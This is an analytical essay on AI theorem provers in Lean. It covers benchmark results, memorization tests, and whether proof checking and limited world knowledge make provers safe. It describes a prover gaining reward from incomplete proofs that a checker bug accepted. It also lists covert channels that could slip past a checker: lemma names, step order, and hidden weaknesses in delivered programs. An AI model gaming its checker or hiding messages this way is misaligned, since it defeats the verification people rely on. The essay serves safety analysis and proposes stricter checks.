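The added material never improved a score by more than three percentage points. Nabi and colleagues conclude that the graph helps small models and hurts large ones, but the evidence for this is weak. The graph had a significant effect on only two of the five models. The small Goedel prover solved 14 more problems with it (p = 0.029), and the large Qwen model solved 14 fewer (p = 0.007). They also made 20 comparisons, so they could expect about one p-value below 0.05 by chance.

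The large Goedel prover scored only 208 with both kinds of material because 28 prompts were too long for it, and the researchers counted those problems as failures. On the other 460 problems, it solved 208 with the material and 214 without it.

Training on Lean made a much bigger difference. With nothing added to the prompt, the Goedel provers scored about 35 and 36 percentage points higher than the Qwen models of the same size. Nabi and colleagues conclude that knowledge in the weights matters far more than knowledge in the prompt, which seems right for this kind of reference material. But each Goedel prover has the same general pretraining as the Qwen model it came from, so the gap shows the effect of the later training, which taught both mathematics and Lean, partly through proofs that Lean had accepted. The experiment doesn't show how well that training would have worked without Qwen's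 general knowledge.

The setup also gave the added material little chance to help. The material appeared only in the prompt for the first attempt. Sonnet solved 210 problems on that attempt with the mathlib entries and 198 with nothing added, but after three attempts it had solved 290 with the entries and 299 without them. The researchers also switched off thinking mode in the four Qwen and Goedel models, and a prover that could reason at length might make better use of a list of theorems. Switching it off may also help explain why the small Goedel prover solved only 42.0% of the problems, when its developers report 84.6% on the test half of miniF2F.

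The sets of solved problems did differ somewhat between conditions. Sonnet solved 388 problems in at least one of the four conditions, compared with 365 with nothing added. The combined set draws on four times as many attempts, so Nabi and colleagues also counted only the first eight attempts in each condition, for a total of 32. The combined set was still larger, by 5 problems for Sonnet and 27 for the small Goedel prover.

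However, the union includes four fresh starts, while the run with nothing added has one start and 31 revisions. A prover that begins with a bad idea may benefit more from a fresh start than from another revision. Four runs of eight attempts with nothing added would show how much of the gain comes from restarting.

Added context can matter more when the theorems belong to a specialised project. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter model on 105 theorems about seL4, an operating-system kernel with formally verified code. The original model proved 1 theorem. Adding context to the prompt raised this to 6, training on proofs with written reasoning raised it to 24, and using both raised it to 57. A general model has probably learned less about seL4's inner workings than about school algebra, so the prompt can add more new information. The model also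 seems to need training to use that information well.

### Testing for remembered solutions

A prover may get part of its score by remembering problems. In *FormalTCS*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce this risk by using 143 recent papers on theoretical computer science. To check for memorization, they gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 partial theorem statements, the beginnings of proofs and anonymous descriptions of results, and asked them to fill in the rest. The models' versions were less than 9.6% similar to the originals. With eight attempts per theorem, Opus 5 still formally proved 28.7% of the theorems, and GPT-5.6 Sol proved 26.6%.

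This suggests the models didn't need to remember the text of the papers. But they could have learned a paper's main idea without being able to reproduce its wording, and the similarity test wouldn't detect that.

The seL4 researchers instead compared their prover's finished proofs with the human ones. Of the 341 theorems it proved, 93.55% had proofs that differed from the human versions. This rules out exact copying in most cases, but a copied proof with small changes would also count as different.

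The AIME results in Ren and colleagues' paper allow another rough check. DeepSeek published the base model in 2024, so its pretraining can't have included the 2025 competition. The prover proved four of the seven problems from 2024 and two of the eight from 2025. Remembering some of the older solutions would produce such a gap, but with so few problems, so could chance, easily. The two it proved from 2025 were also numbers 1 and 2 on their exams, and AIME problems generally get harder as the numbers rise.

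A better test would use both old and new problems, in original versions and in altered ones like those that the developers of Pythagoras-Prover made from miniF2F. Altering a problem can make it harder for other reasons, so the new problems would serve as a control. The effect of familiarity would then be

(old original − old altered) − (new original − new altered),

where each term is the prover's score on those problems. For example, if the score falls from 80% to 65% on the old problems and from 60% to 55% on the new ones, the estimate is 15 − 5 = 10 percentage points. The new problems would have to come from after the end of training, and the alterations would have to be equally difficult in both groups.

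### Testing what a specialised prover still knows

None of these experiments tests whether a prover still knows facts from outside mathematics. Ren and colleagues evaluated DeepSeek-Prover-V2 on five sets of formal problems, and Nabi and colleagues also used only mathematical problems.

To find out, researchers could give the same general-knowledge questions to a prover and to the general model it came from. Goedel-Prover-V2 and Qwen3 would be a convenient pair. The questions should cover subjects far from mathematics, such as history, medicine and chemistry. With four possible answers to each question, guessing gives a score of 25%, so one measure of the knowledge that survives is

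retention = (prover's score − 25%) / (general model's score − 25%).

If the general model scores 75% and the prover 65%, retention is 0.8.

A low score would be hard to interpret, because the prover may retain the knowledge but respond to ordinary questions with Lean code. Researchers could avoid this by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the four answers, without having it generate text. They could also briefly fine-tune the prover on questions from one subject and test it on another. If fine-tuning on geography questions restored its ability to answer chemistry questions, the chemistry must already have been in the weights. As a control, they should apply the same fine-tuning to a network trained only on formal text.

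A prover might retain facts perfectly without those facts helping it prove theorems. To test whether they help, researchers would have to train several versions of a prover that differ only in their pretraining data. One could be pretrained on general text, another on only mathematics and code, and a third on only formal proofs. All would get the same amount of training and the same Lean practice, then be tested on new problems. If the version pretrained on only mathematics and code matched the one pretrained on general text, facts from outside mathematics would have made no measurable contribution.

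This would be very expensive for a model the size of DeepSeek-Prover-V2, but more practical with a small, open prover such as NanoProof. However, a model that small might not learn enough from general text to benefit from it, so a negative result would not rule out a benefit for larger provers.

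## What proof checking guarantees about a prover with world knowledge

The experiments described so far don't show how much a specialised prover still knows about biology, computer security or people. Whether that matters for safety depends on which of two claims one makes. The checking claim is that people can accept a checked proof whoever wrote it. The ignorance claim is that a system trained to write formal proofs knows too little about the world to be dangerous. Both appear in the literature on guaranteed safe AI, and they are easy to confuse because both seem to make a powerful prover safe to use. But for a prover built from a general chat model, the checking claim can hold fully even when the ignorance claim is completely false.

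### Two arguments with different premises

Dalrymple and colleagues make the checking claim for any AI system whose output comes with a proof. Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. Proofs are hard to find but easy to check. A few hundred lines of human-written code can do the checking, so people can inspect the checker itself.
2. A correct checker accepts only valid proofs, no matter who wrote them.
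3. The safety specification and the world model are good enough for the purpose.
4. People can therefore rely on an output that passes, without understanding either the proof or the system that wrote it.

None of these steps mentions what the prover knows. It could be ignorant, brilliant or malicious.

The ignorance claim answers a practical question, namely who will write all these proofs. Formal verification currently takes a great deal of specialised human labour, and Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI systems could take over much of it:

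1. The prover interacts only with a proof assistant and can only add to a library of formal facts.
2. It trains only on mathematics and computer science, including texts in natural language.
3. It therefore never takes actions that meaningfully affect the world, never learns to communicate with people except about formal statements and theories, and has no significant knowledge outside those two fields.
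4. This limits its potential to seek power, so it could reach a near-expert level without raising significant safety concerns.

They put this cautiously, as something that may be possible.

English reasoning leaves the checking claim intact, because neither the comments nor the reasoning trace is part of the derivation that the kernel checks.

English mathematics doesn't contradict the ignorance claim either, because the claim's second premise allows it. But several of today's provers learned much else along with their English. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Goedel-Prover-V2 started from general language models, and EasyProver uses a general chat model. Deleting their traces would leave everything else they know in the weights. AlphaProof and NanoProof, which trained on mathematics and code, come much closer to satisfying the premise.

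The training plan that Dalrymple and colleagues outline also casts doubt on the second premise. A system at ASL-3 would first index all the mathematical and computer science literature. On Anthropic's risk scale, ASL-3 covers systems that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or can act autonomously to a small degree. Similarly capable language models would then extract statements from the literature and formalise them. The prover would be a large language model with access to a search system, and could work from English proof sketches. The plan doesn't specify what this model would be trained on beforehand. If it had the usual general pretraining, the second premise would be false from the start.

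Even a prover that met the premise might not be harmless. Computer science includes computer security, so a prover that had read all of it could know a lot about attacking software even if it knew nothing about chemistry. The same paper suggests that the vulnerability of critical infrastructure to cyberattack may be one of the biggest sources of catastrophic risk today.

### What gets past the checker

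The prover can choose among many valid proofs of a theorem, and its choices can add information to the file without affecting whether the checker accepts it.

| Part of the file | What it can carry | How to remove it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments | Any text at all | Delete them after the search | Readers lose the explanation |
| Names of lemmas and variables | Short messages; ten freely chosen letters hold 47 bits | Rename everything by a fixed rule | People find the lemmas harder to search and reuse |
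| Order of independent steps | About 61 bits for 20 steps, which allow 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders | Sort the steps by a fixed rule | The argument may be harder to follow |
| Lemmas, constants and overall structure | Mathematical know-how, such as the 5/28 in the completed square | Keep the theorem and discard the proof | Nobody can study the proof or check it again |

Most of this information is useful. A good lemma name describes the lemma's purpose, and mathematicians often read a proof for its structure. The figures are only an upper limit on how much a prover could hide there.

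If people choose the questions and need only the answers, they can close these channels almost completely. Later work can rely on the theorem without its proof. Each question then returns a yes or a no, which is at most one bit. (How long the prover takes may reveal a little more.)

However, most of the uses that Dalrymple and colleagues have in mind require a product as well as a proof. The prover, or another AI system working with it, delivers a program, a design or a molecule, which can't be discarded after the check. The proof covers only the properties in the specification. Two programs can both meet the specification and differ in every other respect, so either could contain a hidden message or a deliberate weakness that the specification doesn't rule out. Accepting only short designs would reduce this freedom, but a short design can still be unsafe.

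### A new skill that turned out to be a software fault

Proof checking is reliable only if the kernel is sound and other software passes the proof to the kernel and reports the result correctly. In the case of DeepSeek-Prover-V2, that other software failed to do so.

In the first version of the paper (30 April 2025), under the heading "Skill Discovery by Reinforcement Learning", Ren and colleagues reported that the 7-billion-parameter model, writing Lean without reasoning first, had solved 13 PutnamBench problems that the 671-billion-parameter model had not, raising their combined total from 49 to 62. They attributed this to the smaller model's unusual technique for handling the sizes of finite sets, and printed two examples in an appendix.

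In a forum thread about the paper by Ren and colleagues, a Lean user pointed out that neither of the two example proofs seemed to prove anything nontrivial. Others ran the proofs through their own checkers and confirmed that both were incomplete. One contributor noticed that a printed proof ignored most of the theorem's assumptions, which is a good reason to be suspicious even before running any software.

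The fault was in Lean's front end, the part that reads a file and reports errors to the user. In the older version of Lean that DeepSeek used, some incomplete proofs produced no warning and never reached the kernel, so the kernel had not accepted a false proof. A developer of the previous DeepSeek prover explained that its checking program had relied on Lean's messages, and thought the new one probably did too. Such a program would accept a proof whenever Lean reported no problem.

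Reinforcement learning makes this kind of failure likely. If an incomplete proof passes once by accident, it earns a reward, and training makes similar attempts more common. This can happen without world knowledge or any intention to cheat, so a prover trained without human text could learn the same trick from the verdicts alone. World knowledge might help a model learn it faster, though, since a general model has probably read Lean's source code and bug reports.

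Repeated sampling makes a fault in the checker more serious. Suppose, for example, that a checking program wrongly accepts one in every 1,000 failed attempts at a theorem that the prover can't prove. With 1,024 attempts, the chance of at least one false success is

1 − 0.999¹⁰²⁴ ≈ 64%.

This is the pass@k formula with p as the rate of false acceptance. A fault that would hardly matter when checking a few human proofs can therefore inflate a benchmark score considerably.

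### What the recount found

Lean users found only one incomplete proof among the 439 that DeepSeek had released for miniF2F. That proof was in the validation half, so the score of 88.9% on the test half didn't change.

DeepSeek sent its 49 PutnamBench proofs to George Tsoukalas, who maintains the benchmark. In June 2025 he reported in the thread on Ren and colleagues' paper that all 49 had passed a stricter checker, SafeVerify. But when he compared the formal statements with the English problems, he found small errors in two that made them much easier than intended. With the corrected statements, the count fell to 47 of 657.

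The incomplete proofs did not cause the drop from 49 to 47, because they came from the small model, whose 13 extra problems were never part of the 49. In August 2025, Lean users reported that Ren and colleagues had acknowledged in their revised paper that the small model used the fault to pass several PutnamBench problems. This also undermines the finding that the small model did better on PutnamBench without reasoning, because an unknown number of those 23 successes were not real proofs.

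The revised paper says that the large model did not show this behaviour. This is a little doubtful, because the large model seems to have written the incomplete miniF2F proof. That proof disappeared from the released files, and the large model's count for that group of validation problems fell from 18 to 17.

### Valid proofs of the wrong theorem

A prover can also succeed because somebody made a mistake in the statement. Rute, Zhu and Meiburg (2025), in *ProverBench*, a Lean forum thread about benchmark errors, discuss a problem from the test half of miniF2F. In English, it says that if

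(⁴√11)^(3x − 3) = 1/5,

then (⁴√11)^(6x + 2) = 121/25. The Lean version expressed the fourth root as 11 to the power 1/4. But Lean took the 1 and the 4 as natural numbers, for which 1/4 equals 0. Since 11⁰ = 1, the assumption became 1 = 1/5. No x satisfies that, so any conclusion follows.

Kimina-Prover didn't prove the theorem, but DeepSeek-Prover-V2 did, by deriving a contradiction from the theorem's assumption. The kernel was right to accept the proof, because the Lean statement is true, but the proof has nothing to do with the original problem. This failure is more awkward than the incomplete proofs because even a better checker would accept it.

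DeepSeek's own benchmark, also called ProverBench, had more of these errors. Rute and colleagues found that roughly a third of its 325 problems declared extra axioms, some of them contradictory. One problem was about a particular linear function T with T(1, 0) = 3, but its axiom stated this for every linear function T, including the zero function, so it implied 0 = 3. A prover could use that contradiction to prove anything. Rute suggested that some of DeepSeek's successes on the benchmark might have relied on contradictory axioms, but nobody in the discussion counted them.

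Errors in a statement can also lower a score. Another ProverBench problem gives a remainder for primes of the form 4n + 3 and 0 for all other primes. The remainder for the prime 2 is actually 1, so the statement is false and has no valid proof.

### An audit of the published proofs

*ProofGate* (Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu, 2026) checked the miniF2F proofs that the developers of three provers released. Its software lists the axioms each proof uses, looks for forbidden tactics, tries to refute the statement, and scores how well the Lean matches the English.

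| Released proofs | Number | Pass if the compiler is trusted | Pass under the strict standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, both halves of miniF2F | 438 | 438 | 438 |
| Kimina-Prover-72B, test half | 197 | 197 | 186 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | None to check | – | – |

The 11 Kimina proofs that fail the strict standard all use a tactic that runs compiled code and accepts the result. This is a legitimate way to do a long calculation, but relying on it means trusting Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. The files released as Goedel's proofs contain only the problem statements, each ending in `sorry`. Outsiders therefore can't confirm the reported scores from these files, though the scores may still be correct.

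The total for DeepSeek is one lower than the 439 proofs it first released, which is consistent with the incomplete proof having been removed. The audit therefore supports the remaining proofs but would not have shown whether every proof in the original release passed.

The results for the statements were worse. Yang and colleagues estimate that 15.2% of the statements in DeepSeek's test set don't match the English. If this refers to the 217 released test proofs, it is about 33 of them. The estimate comes from a language model that measures similarity of meaning, so it can easily be wrong about a particular problem. It is within 1.2 percentage points of another project's rate from expert annotations, but two methods can agree on the rate while flagging different statements. A mismatch also doesn't always make a problem easier. Still, together with the perfect kernel results, the estimate suggests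 that the statement is the more likely source of error after a careful recheck.

### Repairing the check

Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, recommended recompiling every proof and checking which axioms it uses, much as EasyProver's developers do. Rute also recommended comparing the theorem with a separate reference copy and running lean4checker, an independent tool that extracts the finished proof and rechecks it with the kernel.

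No single check is enough. Rute calls lean4checker the gold standard in general, but points out that it alone would have missed the incomplete proofs, because Lean had never stored those theorems, so there was nothing to extract. The axiom check would have exposed them, but only by accident, with a message that the theorem didn't exist.

SafeVerify combines several of these checks. It compares the prover's file with a reference file in which the theorem ends in `sorry`. One Lean user tested the idea with a file that redefined the square root symbol and then "proved" that the square root of 2 is 2. SafeVerify rejected the file because the theorem no longer matched the reference.

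Another contributor to the discussion with Rute urged developers to use the safest checking during training, not only for the final results. This slows training down, but it is better than discovering afterwards that a model has spent weeks learning to exploit a bug. Lean is also a full programming language, so checking a file can mean running code that the prover wrote, and it is sensible to do this on an isolated machine. Checking also depends on the hardware working as intended. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical weaknesses in the hardware.

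Statements need a different kind of inspection. Rute suggests first checking whether the English claim is true, then looking for missing conditions and edge cases such as zero. A prover can help by trying to refute the statement or derive a contradiction from its assumptions. This test would have caught the problem about the fourth root. It wouldn't catch a true and consistent statement that differs from the intended one, because only someone who understands the intended meaning can recognize the mismatch.

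### Limiting what the prover knows

With these repairs, the checking claim holds up well for mathematics. The repairs don't support the ignorance claim, because they don't change the prover's weights. Developers have three main ways to limit what a prover knows or passes on, with very different drawbacks.

The easiest precaution is to remove the English from the prover's output. Deleting comments after the search loses no proofs, but a prover like Aristotle needs its comments until the search is over. Removing them protects the people and programs that receive the proofs. The model keeps its world knowledge, however, so anyone who steals the weights or gets permission to ask other questions can still use it.

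A more ambitious option is to use general models only to prepare training data. A chat model could translate problems, write plans and explain proofs, and a separate prover could learn from this material and then work alone. DeepSeek and others already do something similar, but they train networks that have already had general pretraining. To build a prover that really lacks world knowledge, developers would have to start with an untrained network and filter all its training data. They would have to remove a lot, since even mathematical text contains epidemic models and word problems about explosives, and code documentation covers every subject people write programs about.

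Training a prover on filtered data would probably make it less capable, at least at first. Goedel-Prover-V2 solved far fewer PutnamBench problems by itself than Hilbert did with Gemini writing the plans. But AlphaProof reached a very high level with a network trained on mathematics and code, so a filtered prover need not be weak. It would need its own expensive pretraining, and someone would still have to guard the general model that prepared the data.

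Training a prover without any human text, as in Minimo, gives the strongest assurance that it lacks world knowledge, but has so far produced the weakest provers. People would also have to supply the statements they want proved.

Those statements can reintroduce world knowledge. A formal world model of how molecules cause disease contains facts about disease, even if it has no English. A prover that trains on its own proofs about that model might retain some of those facts. Developers could restore the original weights after each job, but the prover would then lose what it had learned about proving similar theorems.

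### Who writes the specification

The most obvious objection to the ignorance claim is that guaranteed safe AI needs world knowledge anyway. One example in the paper is a system that screens orders for synthetic DNA. Its specification has to reject sequences that could help someone produce a pathogen, and its world model has to relate molecular structures to disease. Writing either one requires a lot of biological knowledge.

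Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to help with this work. Language models could write the world model as a program that people can read. Other AI systems could propose specifications, criticise them, or look for cases where two versions differ. A harder example is the rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful can depend on almost any fact about the world, so the system that formalises this rule would need at least as much world knowledge as the chatbot has.

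The answer is to give this work to a different system. The paper credits the researcher Eric Drexler with an earlier model of safe AI that separates specification, problem-solving and checking. One system with knowledge of biology would write formal descriptions, another with knowledge of mathematics would search for proofs, and a small program would check the proofs. Experts could audit the descriptions before any proof search began, and the prover would never need a conversation about pathogens. This is a good answer for the prover, but it only works if the systems are separate, because a general chat model that plays both roles has the same knowledge in each.

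Separation also means that the proof doesn't cover the system that writes the specification. If that system's world model is wrong, the prover may return a valid proof of a statement that doesn't match reality, much as DeepSeek-Prover-V2 did with the fourth root of 11. That error survived even though it was in a one-line school problem and everyone had access to the English version. A mistake in a model of human disease would be far harder to spot, and a prover that searches hard for any valid proof is good at finding and exploiting such mistakes.

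The system that writes the DNA specification would also have to know which sequences make a pathogen dangerous. Developers would have to guard it as carefully as any other model with that knowledge, no matter how little the prover knew.
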